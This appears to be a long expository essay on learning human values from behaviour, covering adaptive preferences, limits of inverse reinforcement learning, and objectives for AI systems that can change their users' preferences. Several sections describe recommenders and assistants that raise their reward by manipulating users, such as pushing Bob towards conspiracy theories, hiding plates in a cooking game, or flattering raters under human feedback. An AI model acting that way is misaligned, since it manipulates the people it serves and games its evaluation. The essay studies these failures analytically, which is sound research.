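Engineers who build AI systems to learn what people value must also decide how far to trust preferences. Their decisions are harder to notice than a published weight because they are built into a formula for how people choose. If the formula leaves out something that restricted a person's choice, the system may infer that she wanted whatever the restriction left her with.

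### From choices to a reward function

In inverse reinforcement learning, a system observes what people do and looks for a reward function that would explain it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a model's answers, and developers fit a reward function to these judgements and train the model to give answers that score highly.

Both methods usually assume that people choose roughly, though not perfectly, in line with their preferences. The most common version of this assumption, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe and criticise in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, is the logistic choice rule, or Boltzmann rule. When a person chooses between A and B, it gives the probability that she takes A as

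P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β[U(A) − U(B)])).

Here U(A) is the value she expects from A, and β is her sensitivity, which measures how closely her choices follow those values. If β is zero, she chooses at random. If it is very large, she almost always takes the better option. In between, she sometimes takes the worse option, and does so more often when the options are close in value.

A learner uses the rule in reverse. If a person takes A in a share p of cases, the rule implies that

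U(A) − U(B) = (1/β) × ln(p / (1 − p)).

If raters prefer a short answer to a long one three times out of four and β is 1, the short answer scores ln 3, or about 1.1, higher than the long one. Given many comparisons between many answers, the system adjusts all the scores together to make the recorded judgements as likely as possible.

The rule allows for random mistakes, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people also depart from it systematically, for example by giving losses extra weight. The learner also needs an accurate description of the options, or it can infer the wrong values even from sensible choices.

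### A worker who rarely asks for more

Suppose a brickyard hires afresh every month. Rosa can accept 80 for the month or ask for 100, but if she asks, there is a 30 per cent chance that the owner will dismiss her and she will earn nothing. She values money at its face value, so asking is worth 0.7 × 100 = 70 to her. With a sensitivity of 0.1, the probability that she asks is

1 / (1 + e^(−0.1 × (70 − 80))) = 1 / (1 + e) ≈ 27 per cent.

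Now suppose a learner has her record of choices and the two rates of pay, but no information about dismissals. It treats her as choosing between 100 and 80, and calculates

U(100) − U(80) = (1/0.1) × ln(0.27/0.73) ≈ −10.

This learner infers that Rosa values the higher pay 10 points less than the lower pay. If the learner then negotiated for her with an employer willing to pay 100, it would settle for 80.

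Lena works in the same yard and doesn't believe the owner would dismiss anyone. But she grew up thinking it improper for a woman to ask for a man's wage, so pay of 100 that she had to ask for would be worth only 70 to her. That makes asking worth 10 less to her than accepting, and she too asks 27 per cent of the time. The learner's figure is correct for Lena, whose preference has adapted, but wrong for Rosa, who is making the best of a bad situation. Baber thinks most such women are like Rosa.

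If the owner now guarantees that nobody will be fired for asking, and Rosa believes him, asking is worth 100 to her and she does it 88 per cent of the time. Lena never feared dismissal, so at first she still asks 27 per cent of the time. She may change after a year of working beside women who earn 100. A learner that stopped collecting data in the first month would miss any such change.

Some women will resemble both Rosa and Lena. Marta, like Lena, values the higher pay at 70, but like Rosa, she fears dismissal, so asking is worth only 0.7 × 70 = 49 to her.

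| | Asks when there is a 30 per cent risk | Asks after the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa, who fears dismissal | 27% | 88% |
| Lena, who thinks asking improper | 27% | 27% |
| Marta, who does both | 4% | 27% |

Marta asks much more often after the guarantee, which shows that fear had been holding her back. But she still asks far less often than Rosa, so adaptation may have played a part too.

### Why more behaviour does not settle the matter

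A learner that observed Rosa both before and after the guarantee would do better, but it would still need to know how large she thought the risk was. Write q for the chance of dismissal she believed in and v for the value she puts on the higher pay. Asking 27 per cent of the time before the guarantee and 88 per cent after it gives two equations:

β × [(1 − q)v − 80] = −1

β × (v − 80) = 2.

Solving the equations for v gives v = 120 / (1.5 − q). Everything she did is consistent with her thinking the risk was 30 per cent, valuing the higher pay at 100 and having a sensitivity of 0.1. It is also consistent with her thinking the risk was 50 per cent, valuing the higher pay at 120 and having a sensitivity of 0.05.

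A stranger account fits Rosa's choices equally well. Suppose she hates money, so that pay of 80 is worth −80 to her and pay of 100 is worth −100. Suppose she also tends to choose whatever she likes less, with a sensitivity of −0.1. The two minus signs cancel out, so she asks 27 per cent of the time before the guarantee and 88 per cent after it, just as she would if she liked money and chose sensibly.

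Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that this difficulty is general in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They separate a person's reward function R, which represents what she values, from her planner p, which is whatever turns those values into behaviour, including all her biases. Her policy π is what she does in every possible situation. A learner observes π and has to find a pair for which

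p(R) = π.

For any reward function, some planner makes this equation true, because a planner could produce Rosa's behaviour regardless of what she valued. More data wouldn't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the learner knows how the person would act in every situation and how the world would respond.

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce it, and find that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help either. One very short explanation is that Rosa values nothing and simply behaves as she does. Another is that she values each thing she does for its own sake and chooses perfectly. Both need little more than a description of her behaviour. A realistic explanation must also include how strongly each of her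 biases affects her, which probably makes it longer. Reversing both her values and her way of choosing, as in the example of Rosa hating money, adds only a couple of minus signs to the explanation.

The claim about realistic explanations is a conjecture, supported by evidence about how complicated human biases are and how much people disagree about what is rational. The results about simplicity also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the correct explanation was the shortest. But the basic result, that behaviour is compatible with any values, depends on neither the conjecture nor the assumption about language. Economists face the same difficulty with the worker who chose between an apple and chocolate.

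People still manage to judge what others want, and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that they must share assumptions they did not learn from behaviour alone. They call these normative assumptions and think AI systems will need some too. One example is that people usually prefer more pay to less, which would rule out the idea that Rosa hates money. But a learner that relied heavily on this assumption would treat Lena's reluctance as fear or error, and infer that she wants 100 as much as Rosa does. A learner that assumed people choose what they want from the options on its list would treat Rosa as if she were Lena. Whoever chooses the assumption therefore largely decides, before seeing any data, how the system will handle adaptive preferences.

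### Evidence from outside the choice

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking at how a person reaches her decision. They imagine Alice, who holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She might call because she wants to win money and thinks, based on the cards, that she probably has the better hand. Or she might call because she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him and thinks, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, but we would have to be sure that the parts of the program represented what their labels suggested.

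We can ask Rosa what she thinks the owner would do, though we can't inspect her beliefs directly as we could a program's. If she puts the chance of dismissal at 30 per cent, the two equations have a single solution, provided she chooses by the logistic rule. Lena would say that the owner wouldn't dismiss anyone, so a learner could tell the two women apart even before the guarantee. As in the ministry's interviews, the answers have to be private.

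Asking about social expectations may also help. *Whose Norms?* (2026) asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States what they would personally do in 63 social situations and what most people would consider appropriate. Where the two answers differ, a learner has some evidence that the person does not simply follow the norm. But Rosa and Lena could both answer that they would accept 80 and that most people would think this proper. To tell them apart, the learner would need a third question, such as what they would do if nothing bad could happen to them.

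A system also has to use its evidence well. *Do LLMs Learn Our Preferences or Just Our Behaviors?*, a forum post, describes a test of nine language models that researchers presented at a conference in 2025. The models first saw choices in which a value always came with a style of writing, such as kindness with formal language. The researchers then reversed the pairing, so that the kind option was the casual one. On average, the models followed the value only 30 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance, and otherwise followed the style. The models chose correctly when the researchers told them which option expressed which value. They learned only from examples in their instructions, so systems that learn in other ways may do better. But the test resembles Rosa's record before the guarantee, in which higher pay always comes with the risk of dismissal.

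### Whether AI should follow revealed preferences

Some researchers have proposed that an AI system should infer people's goals from their behaviour and then help achieve them. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) of DeepMind compares this with other possible goals of alignment, the effort to make AI act in accordance with human values. He gives three reasons against using revealed preferences, those inferred from behaviour, as the goal: people have preferences that harm themselves, as addicts do; they have preferences about how others should live, some of which are malicious; and their preferences adapt to their circumstances.

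Gabriel supports the third reason by quoting Sen's remark about people who become reconciled to deprivation. They may want less because they mistakenly believe they aren't entitled to hope for more, and an AI system that responded to their preferences could then be acting on data that reflects "entrenched discrimination".

Sen's remark describes Lena well. Rosa isn't reconciled to anything, but if the owner dismisses only women who ask for more, her choices reflect discrimination too. Gabriel's conclusion therefore holds for both women, though they need different remedies. Once a learner understood Rosa's situation correctly, it could serve her by following her preferences. If it understood Lena's situation correctly, it would still assign 100 a value of 70, and someone would have to decide whether to accept that figure.

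Gabriel doesn't think informed preferences solve the problem, because a rational person with all the facts can still have aims that harm her. He sees more promise in aligning AI with people's interests, including health, education and a sense of self-worth, and draws on Sen and Nussbaum to describe them. But that leaves open how a system should balance one person's interests against another's. He ends by looking for principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse as fair. Lena could then help choose the principles, although her upbringing may influence what she thinks is fair as well as what she wants to earn.

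Smart, Ahmed and colleagues read 94 papers to find out what alignment researchers mean by values (*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, August 2026). They began with four influential papers on training AI from human feedback and similar methods, and found 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them and concerned value alignment. They sorted these by number of citations and discarded those that mentioned values only in passing. Two readers then answered thirteen questions about each remaining paper.

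In a review of 94 papers, 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, and 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for them. The method involved maximising utility in 87 per cent, and 91 per cent did not specify which group of people the system should be aligned with. Only 29 papers gave the number of human raters.

These figures probably overstate how much the whole field relies on preferences, because a search that starts from papers about learning from human feedback will mostly find others on the same subject. Readers also had trouble answering some of the questions consistently. Smart and colleagues report average agreement between readers of about 85 per cent, but their figures for individual questions average about 70. Readers agreed 86 per cent of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles, so the finding about preferences is fairly secure. They agreed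 only 51 per cent of the time on whether a paper treated values as fixed or changing, so the estimate that 53 per cent treated them as fixed is unreliable. None of the thirteen questions covered whether a paper considered how people's circumstances had shaped their preferences.

### What people say and what they reward

If choices are unreliable, one alternative is to ask people what they want. Three studies compare the two kinds of evidence. Together they cover ratings of AI answers, choices between gambles and reactions to a social media feed.

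In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (October 2026), Chen, Zheng and Zhu analysed ratings from PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. The 1,396 people in the dataset first said how much they cared about seven qualities in AI answers, such as factual accuracy, safety and creativity. Each person then held several conversations. At the start of each one, up to four models answered the same question, and the person rated every answer from 1 to 100. This produced 29,347 usable ratings of answers from 21 models.

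Answer length was the feature most strongly associated with ratings, although the opening survey hadn't asked about it. An answer one standard deviation longer received about 5.6 more points, after the researchers controlled for its other measured features and for which model wrote it. Cautious phrases, which the researchers used as a sign of safety, made almost no difference to ratings.

The researchers then tested whether people who said they cared about a quality gave higher ratings to answers that had more of it. When they measured the qualities by features of the text, such as the count of numbers and names for factual content, they found no clear link on average. But people who said they cared about a quality did give higher ratings to models that other participants saw as strong in it. Chen and colleagues conclude that the gap between what people say and what they reward depends partly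 on how researchers measure it. Someone who says she wants informative answers may mean it, and may reward long answers because they look informative to her.

Specific requests were more useful. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, and people who had asked for longer ones gave it more. But this information hardly helped predict individual ratings. A model fitted to everyone's ratings put pairs of answers in the right order 65.8 per cent of the time. Adding a person's written feedback raised this by 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the average person raised it by 1.11. People typically had only six conversations each, and simulations suggested this was too few to estimate how one person weighs length or anything else. A system with so little data on each user will treat every user much like the average rater.

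In an experiment with lotteries, people's earlier choices predicted their later ones slightly better than their written instructions did. For *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) asked 267 American adults to choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then to write instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. Participants next made their own choices from 13 new pairs. The agent predicted 74 per cent of the new choices when it had seen only a person's earlier choices, 71 per cent when it had seen only their instructions, and 65 per cent when it had no information about them. Two well-selected earlier choices predicted the new ones as well as the written instructions did.

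Ellis and Huang attribute most of the gap to the difficulty of writing good instructions. When they had an AI model write instructions based on a person's 13 choices, an agent using them predicted 73 per cent of that person's new choices. Participants also couldn't tell which agent would serve them better. Among those for whom one agent was more accurate, 56 per cent picked it, which is not significantly better than guessing.

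The experiment suits its question because each lottery came with its true probabilities and nobody risked losing her job by choosing one. The researchers counted an agent as successful if it predicted a person's later choices. In the brickyard, a system that always predicted that Rosa would accept 80 would be right 73 per cent of the time without learning anything about how much she wants 100. We can use predictive accuracy to compare choices with instructions only when we already trust the later choices to reflect what people want.

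Social media companies have to rank posts with little evidence of what users want beyond what they click on, share or linger over. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared such behaviour with what users say. In February 2023 they collected two sets of posts for each of 806 Twitter users. One set contained the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown, which it selected by predicting what the user would engage with. The other contained the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The researchers mixed the two sets and asked users about each post, including whether they wanted to see posts like it.

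Users liked the algorithm's posts slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political posts less than the recent ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's political posts were also much angrier. Experiments at Twitter had shown that people spent more time on the site when the algorithm selected their posts, so judging the algorithm by time spent would have made it look better than asking users did.

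Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each user from the ten posts she said she most wanted. It contained less anger and less hostility between political groups, but almost all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, and users saw fewer posts by their opponents. Asking people what they want therefore made their feeds less angry but may have made them more one-sided. The researchers had only about twenty posts per user to choose from, and a larger pool might have included posts by opponents that users wanted to read. The accounts a user follows may also reflect what the algorithm showed her in the past, which raises the problem of systems that change preferences.

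### Where unequal standing could enter the data

None of these three studies measures whether a person's place in a social hierarchy shaped what she chose or said. Chen and colleagues used information about participants' backgrounds to predict their ratings, but it made the predictions worse. Even if it had improved them, a difference between women's and men's ratings of some answers would not show whether unequal treatment was the reason. Ellis and Huang recorded age and gender but did not study how participants formed their attitudes to risk. The groups in the Twitter study are political allies and opponents, and neither is necessarily subordinate to the other.

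Hierarchy can affect the data even before anyone studies it, because the people who label and rate material for AI systems are workers too. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) reports that managers watch these workers closely and often reject their answers and withhold pay when the answers don't meet certain standards. A rater who thinks answer B is better but expects the manager to accept only A has good reason to choose A. A learner that treats her rating as her opinion repeats the mistake it made about Rosa.

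Women's stated wages raise a problem similar to the brickyard's. *Gender gap in the desired wages* (2025) reviews evidence that women tend to give lower figures than men when asked what pay they want, expect or would accept. Some of the difference comes from occupation, family responsibilities and commuting. Women may also give lower figures because they avoid conflict in negotiations, as Rosa does, or because they have absorbed beliefs about what is proper, as Lena has. Whichever of these reasons explained a woman's answer, a recruitment system that learned applicants' desired salaries and sought matching offers would carry the gap into her next job.

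No study of value learning seems to have tested directly for the effect of hierarchy yet. The closest recent evidence comes from economics. In *Intimate partner violence and women's economic preferences*, Anderberg, Cassidy and colleagues (2025) examined whether violence by a partner changes how women weigh the present against the future. In two experiments in Ethiopia, they asked randomly selected women to recall specific acts of abuse before choosing between earlier and later rewards. Among women who had experienced such violence, those asked to recall it were significantly more impatient.

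That could be a brief effect of a painful memory, so the researchers also used two randomised programmes, one of cash and one of psychotherapy, that had reduced violence. Women who suffered less violence as a result became more patient. This suggests a more lasting effect, but only if the programmes changed patience solely by reducing violence. Cash might also make a woman more patient because she no longer needs every payment at once, and therapy might do so by relieving her distress. Still, this evidence and the earlier result have different weaknesses, and both suggest that violence makes women less patient.

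A savings app trained on such a woman's choices could infer that she cares little about next year, and keep recommending accounts for impatient people even after the violence had ended. Researchers could use a similar design to test value-learning systems for this error. They could fit a reward function to the choices of several hundred workers like Rosa and Lena, give a random half a credible guarantee against dismissal, and check over the following year how well the function still predicted each half's requests.

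## Choosing an objective for a system that can change its users' preferences

A savings app that advises the same woman for ten years may change how patient she is. If its developers reward it whenever she likes its advice, training can raise its score either by fitting the advice to her or by changing her so that she is easier to advise. Even a perfect method for learning what she wants today would not prevent the second. The developers would still have to decide whether to score the advice by what she wants today, next year or at the end of the ten years.

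### A reward function that moves

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a model of this situation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system takes an action in each state of its environment, and one fixed reward function scores every step. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state has its own reward function,

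R_θ(s, a, s′),

which is the score that someone in that cognitive state would give to action a when it leads from state s to state s′. An action can change the next θ as well as the next state.

In this model, the reward function a person has in one cognitive state also applies to steps that happen while they are in another. For example, a sober man can have a firm view about what a barman should serve him when he is drunk, and he may hold the opposite view once he is drunk.

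In the paper's main example, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and if it does nothing, he has his original preferences, even if he was a conspiracy theorist before.

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Scored by Bob's original preferences | +10 | −100 |
| Scored by his altered preferences | −100 | +100 |

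Suppose the developers score each step by the preferences Bob has at that step. The first push towards conspiracy theories scores −100, because he still has his original preferences, and every later push scores +100. Pushing at each of H steps therefore scores

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200,

while doing nothing scores 10H. Over two steps, doing nothing wins by 20 to 0. Over three steps, pushing wins by 100 to 30, and each further step adds 90 to its lead. A system that maximises this total over three or more steps will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although he objects when it starts.

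Bob's original preferences favour never pushing him, even if he has already become a conspiracy theorist, while his altered preferences favour always pushing him. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous when no single policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. Bob's case is normatively ambiguous, and so is the council's choice between cars and bicycles.

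Developers can settle the ambiguity by choosing a rule that scores whole histories. They can then rewrite the problem as one with a fixed reward function and train a system in the usual way. This works for any such rule, so developers need other grounds for choosing one. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible rules.

### Letting the current self judge

Real-time reward, the rule that goes wrong for Bob, adds up R_θ at each step using the θ of that moment. It is appealing because the person living through a moment seems the right one to judge it. Recommenders trained to maximise engagement over a long period come close to this rule, because each click reflects what the user wants when she clicks.

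Carroll and colleagues prove that real-time reward favours changing people in a broad class of cases. Their theorem covers problems with finitely many states, no randomness and two reward functions, where some available action changes the person and nothing changes her back. Write θ₀ for her original cognitive state and θ₁ for the altered one, s₀ for the starting state and s₁ for the state just after the change. Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average score per step, in the long run, of following policy π from state s and cognitive state θ. Suppose that for some policy π and some ε > 0,

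r̄(π, s₁, θ₁) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε,

where the maximum is over all policies π₀ that never change her. Then, if the planning horizon H is long enough, every policy that maximises real-time reward changes her.

If life after the change would score higher on average than the best life without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will make the change. Changing her may lower the score once, but the gain recurs at every later step. The theorem doesn't quite cover Bob's case, because doing nothing restores his original preferences, but the same arithmetic applies.

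A system can also change people by limiting what they can do. Carroll and colleagues imagine a cooking game in which a robot helps a human player make soup. Each soup takes three onions and one plate. Besides the points for finished soups, the player gets θ from each onion she puts in a pot and 1 − θ from each plate she delivers. Doing a task makes her like it more, so every onion moves θ halfway to 1 and every plate halves it.

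A player who starts at θ = 0 likes only plates and gets one extra point per soup, whereas a player at θ = 1 would get three. The robot can therefore raise her reward by standing in front of the plates. She still wants the soup points, so she turns to the onions. Her θ rises to ½ after the first onion, ¾ after the second and ⅞ after the third. Elster's fox lost his taste for grapes because they happened to hang too high, but here the robot puts the plates out of reach, and the player's change of taste raises the robot's score.

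Real-time reward also adds up scores given by different selves, so it is as sensitive to scale as the comparison between drivers and cyclists. If we divide all of the altered Bob's scores by 20, he still prefers conspiracy theories to none, by +5 to −5. But pushing at every step now scores −100 + 5(H − 1) = 5H − 105, which is below 10H for any horizon H. The system now leaves Bob alone, even though neither the original nor the altered Bob's preferences have changed.

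In another of the paper's examples, both selves want the system to do nothing. The original self scores inaction 5 and influence 0, and the altered self scores them 25 and 20. Doing nothing for ten steps gives a total of 50. Influencing the person for nine steps and stopping at the tenth gives 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. Real-time reward therefore favours influence that both selves reject, only because the altered self scores both options higher.

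A defender of the rule might say that if Bob really dreaded becoming a conspiracy theorist, he would score the first push far below −100, and lower still if he had more years ahead of him. Carroll and colleagues reply that the altered Bob could then raise his own scores, the original Bob could lower his again, and so on indefinitely.

### Letting another self judge

Final reward scores the whole history by the preferences the person ends up with. People often judge better in hindsight, but this rule gives a system even more reason to change Bob. Pushing him at every step scores 100H, because he ends up approving of all of it, while doing nothing scores 10H. Pushing scores higher than doing nothing even when there is only one step. Carroll and colleagues think that standard training from human feedback resembles this rule. A rater scores an answer after reading it, so an answer can score well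 because it flatters her or hides what she would have objected to.

Initial reward scores every step by the preferences the person had at the start. Each push scores −100 under Bob's original preferences, so the system leaves him alone. Training resembles this rule if developers learn a reward function once and then optimise a system against it for a long time. Later preferences don't affect the score, so the system may seem to have nothing to gain by changing them.

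One problem with this rule is that it can keep people from changing. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learn his preferences, the system will keep him one, and will push him back if he recovers. Relearning his preferences every month may not help, since each month he will say he wants more of the same. In the cooking game, the robot would stop a player who likes only plates from dropping an onion into a pot, in case she came to like doing it.

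*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) found a similar loss in a simulated population, where anchoring assistants more strongly to people's past preferences lowered overall utility. Updating the assistants' models of their users faster may offset part of this loss, but it also brings the rule closer to judging by current preferences, which the assistants can influence.

The other trouble is that initial reward can itself favour changing people. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if poetry would not make him happy. He does nothing about it, but an AI assistant could motivate him to pursue it. If he became a poet, he would come to hate that life.

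The best policy by Derek's original preferences is to encourage him at every step. This changes his preferences, because living as a poet is what makes him averse to poetry. The rule doesn't reward the system for causing that change, but Derek can't get what he first wanted without it. The system then keeps encouraging him after he wants to stop. Carroll and colleagues score each such step at −10 by his new preferences. Suppose each step of encouragement scores +10 by his original preferences, a figure invented for illustration. Twenty steps then total 200 by his original preferences, but 10 − 190 = −180 by the preferences he has at each step. The 200 would stay the same however low his later scores were. Parfit's young nobleman wanted his wife to treat his older self similarly.

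Final reward gives a stranger result for Derek. The best policy under this objective is to encourage him until the last step and then leave him alone. He then lapses into ambition, writes nothing, and looks back with approval on all the poetry.

Carroll and colleagues also consider judging each step by the preferences the person would have had by then if the system had done nothing. This allows for ordinary growth, so it need not hold people to their first opinions. But Derek would have stayed ambitious if left alone, so his undisturbed preferences also favour making him a poet. The rule also gives no weight to preferences that people could reach only with help. If a man would never have come to enjoy exercise without a trainer, the trainer's work would be judged by the tastes of someone who hates exercise.

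The last rule of this kind picks one privileged reward function and uses it throughout. That function might reflect the preferences a person would have if she knew more and thought faster, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. The rule works well if someone chooses the function well, but that person must then judge whose preferences count. If the function reflects Derek's ambitious preferences, the system makes him a poet again.

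### Limiting what the system may do

The remaining three objectives restrict the system. The strictest maximises real-time reward but allows only policies under which the person's preferences develop exactly as they would have done without the system. In symbols, a policy π is allowed only if

P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_{H−1} | π) = P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_{H−1} | doing nothing).

This protects Bob and Derek, but it would also rule out a therapy chatbot that helped a patient stop wanting to harm herself, unless she would have stopped at the same time anyway. Developers may also struggle to define "doing nothing", since a recommender, for example, has to put something at the top of the page.

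A second restriction is to make the system plan only one step ahead, so that it doesn't count the later rewards of changing someone. It then leaves the original Bob alone, since −100 is less than 10, but it would keep pushing him if he were already a conspiracy theorist. It would also always serve clickbait, which a reader enjoys now but which makes them trust the site less tomorrow. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon might make it worthwhile for the system to form addictive habits in users that take weeks to develop.

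It isn't always clear how far ahead a system optimizes. In 2016 YouTube chose each recommendation taking into account how long the user would keep watching in that session. A system trained this way picks one video at a time, but its score also depends on what happens after that video.

Carroll and colleagues propose the last objective themselves and call it ParetoUD, where UD stands for unambiguous desirability. Write EU_θ(π) for the total score that cognitive state θ would expect from policy π. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

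EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every θ the person could reach.

The developers choose a passing policy that they cannot improve for any θ without making it worse for another. The council could proceed in this way when traffic had become so bad that drivers and cyclists both wanted the cycling city. ParetoUD allows a system to change people as long as none of the selves they could become would prefer that it had done nothing.

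However, a policy fails this test if any self the user might become would object to it. An assistant that helps smokers quit fails if a smoker might have a bad week in which she would prefer never to have installed it. Carroll and colleagues accept that doing nothing may often be the only policy that passes.

They work out the best policy under each objective for several examples. The table gives their results for Bob, who starts with his original preferences, for Derek, and for a reader of a site that can serve either news or clickbait.

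| Objective | Bob | Derek | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences judge | Push | Leave alone | News until the last step |
| Final preferences judge | Push | Encourage until the last step | News |
| Initial preferences judge | Leave alone | Encourage | Clickbait |
| Undisturbed preferences judge | Leave alone | Encourage | Clickbait |
| Privileged preferences judge | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
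| No influence allowed | Leave alone | Leave alone | News |
| One step ahead only | Leave alone | Encourage | Clickbait |
| Every reachable self must accept | Leave alone | Leave alone | News |

Initial and undisturbed preferences favour clickbait because the reader likes each sensational headline more than the news until she becomes disillusioned. The two objectives that do well in every column do so partly because leaving people as they are is a good outcome in these examples.

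### An early simulation of a recommender

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried combining three of these ways of judging in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They simulated users whose preferences were directions, like compass bearings, all starting near 130 degrees. At each step, a user saw a selection of items and picked one by a version of the logistic choice rule. She then shifted her preferences towards ones she expected the feed to satisfy, as in Bernheim, Braghieri and their co-authors' model of chosen worldviews. The researchers made choices less random around certain bearings, so users were easier to please once their preferences reached those bearings.

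They trained one recommender to maximise engagement over the long run and another to maximise it one step at a time. A third, also trained for the long run, maximised an equally weighted sum of three scores: engagement measured by the user's current preferences, by her initial ones, and by those she would have developed with a random feed. The random feed stood in for having no recommender.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Random-feed preferences |
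|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One-step engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run sum of three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The first recommender drove users into one small region of the circle. They engaged a great deal with what they found there, but it had almost no value by their initial preferences. The one-step recommender had a weaker version of the same effect. The third kept users much closer to where they began but lost 30 per cent of the engagement. Carroll and colleagues describe that as slightly lower engagement, but a company that sells advertising might consider it a large loss.

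A real company can't see its users' preferences, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from 7,500 simulated histories of what users had seen and chosen. A recommender trained against this model did almost as well, scoring 5.48, 5.61 and 4.43 when the researchers checked it against the users' true preferences. A company could in principle use the method to estimate how a new recommender would change people before releasing it. But the model relied on an assumed rule for how people choose, and the researchers had deliberately built a simulation that rewarded changing users' preferences. We also can't tell from the scores whether users were better off with the third recommender, which would also have held back people who would have been glad to change.

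### When the same numbers call for different answers

In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Diana is lying on the sofa, tired and scrolling through bad news on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. A nudge gives her energy, and she then scores nudges at +100 and being left alone at −100. All four scores are the same as Bob's.

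Any objective that depends only on these scores must therefore treat Diana and Bob the same way. Many people will think that the recommender should leave Bob alone but that the trainer may nudge Diana, and no rule in the table gives both results. One could object that the model omits whatever distinguishes the two cases. Carroll and colleagues largely agree, but they doubt that developers could model everything relevant for a system that deals with hobbies, politics and travel plans.

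Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, try to put some of it in. They think that AI systems will inevitably shape what people want, so developers should govern the change instead of trying to prevent it. They complain that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing, since inaction always passes a test that compares policies with inaction. In their own scheme, a system maximises its best estimate of a person's well-being over time, subject to five constraints:

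- Inner coherence limits the conflict that the system may cause between a person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values.
- Reflective endorsement requires that she not regret the outcome too much by the preferences she has at the end.
- Bounded influence limits how far and how fast the system may move her preferences.
- Epistemic integrity forbids making her more mistaken, on average, about facts that shape what she wants.
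- Empowerment asks the system to keep her options open, and more so the less certain it is about what she wants.

Epistemic integrity can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, because the recommender changes Bob by giving him false beliefs, while Diana need not be wrong about anything when she gets up and goes for a run. This criterion does not help with Derek, who may know exactly what a poet's life is like both before he starts and after he comes to hate it.

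Reflective endorsement does not protect Bob, because it depends on the preferences he has at the end, by which time he is pleased. An assistant could also increase inner coherence in the wrong way. If a smoker wants a cigarette but values her health, it could reduce the conflict by helping her to quit or by persuading her to stop worrying about her health. Kanwal and Tran intend the immediate want to give way to the deeper commitment, but their formula measures only how much the two conflict.

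Bounded influence compares the person's expected preferences under a policy π with those under some baseline policy π₀. If d measures the distance between two sets of preferences, the shift at time t is

Δ(t) = d(E[θ_t | π], E[θ_t | π₀]).

Each Δ(t) must stay below a maximum, and their total must stay within a budget B. The first limit would stop the recommender from converting Bob overnight, and the second would stop it from converting him gradually. The same limits could also stop the smoker's assistant before she lost her craving. Kanwal and Tran let the baseline vary with the purpose, so developers might compare a teaching system with a human tutor instead of with no teaching.

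They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable where people's existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence. Lena, who thought it improper for a woman to ask for a man's wage, would have kept thinking so without intervention. A system held close to that baseline could do little to change her mind. If it were free to depart from the baseline, it would need another standard for judging which changes are improvements.

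Kanwal and Tran call their constraints "meta-preferences", but the developers set them, and users may not share them. The scheme also does not specify how to measure each quantity, how large the limits should be or which baseline to use, and nobody has yet tested it on people. It improves on the eight objectives in one respect by keeping a person's beliefs separate from her preferences, whereas Carroll and colleagues put both into θ.

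### Whether assistants already change what people want

Researchers have begun to measure how AI systems change real users. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to write advice for strangers facing real dilemmas. Before writing, some spent up to ten minutes discussing the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which the researchers had instructed to help people think without naming any values or recommending a decision. The others read a fixed list of considerations that the same models had produced. Everyone then filled in a standard questionnaire about what they valued.

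People who had talked to a model put more weight on personal values, especially their own success and standing, relative to values concerning other people and social order. They differed from the readers by between 0.31 and 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale, or roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. The difference had almost disappeared by the next task, which nobody did with AI. People's opinions of the model did not predict how much their values had shifted, so a company couldn't find the effect by asking users whether they liked its product.

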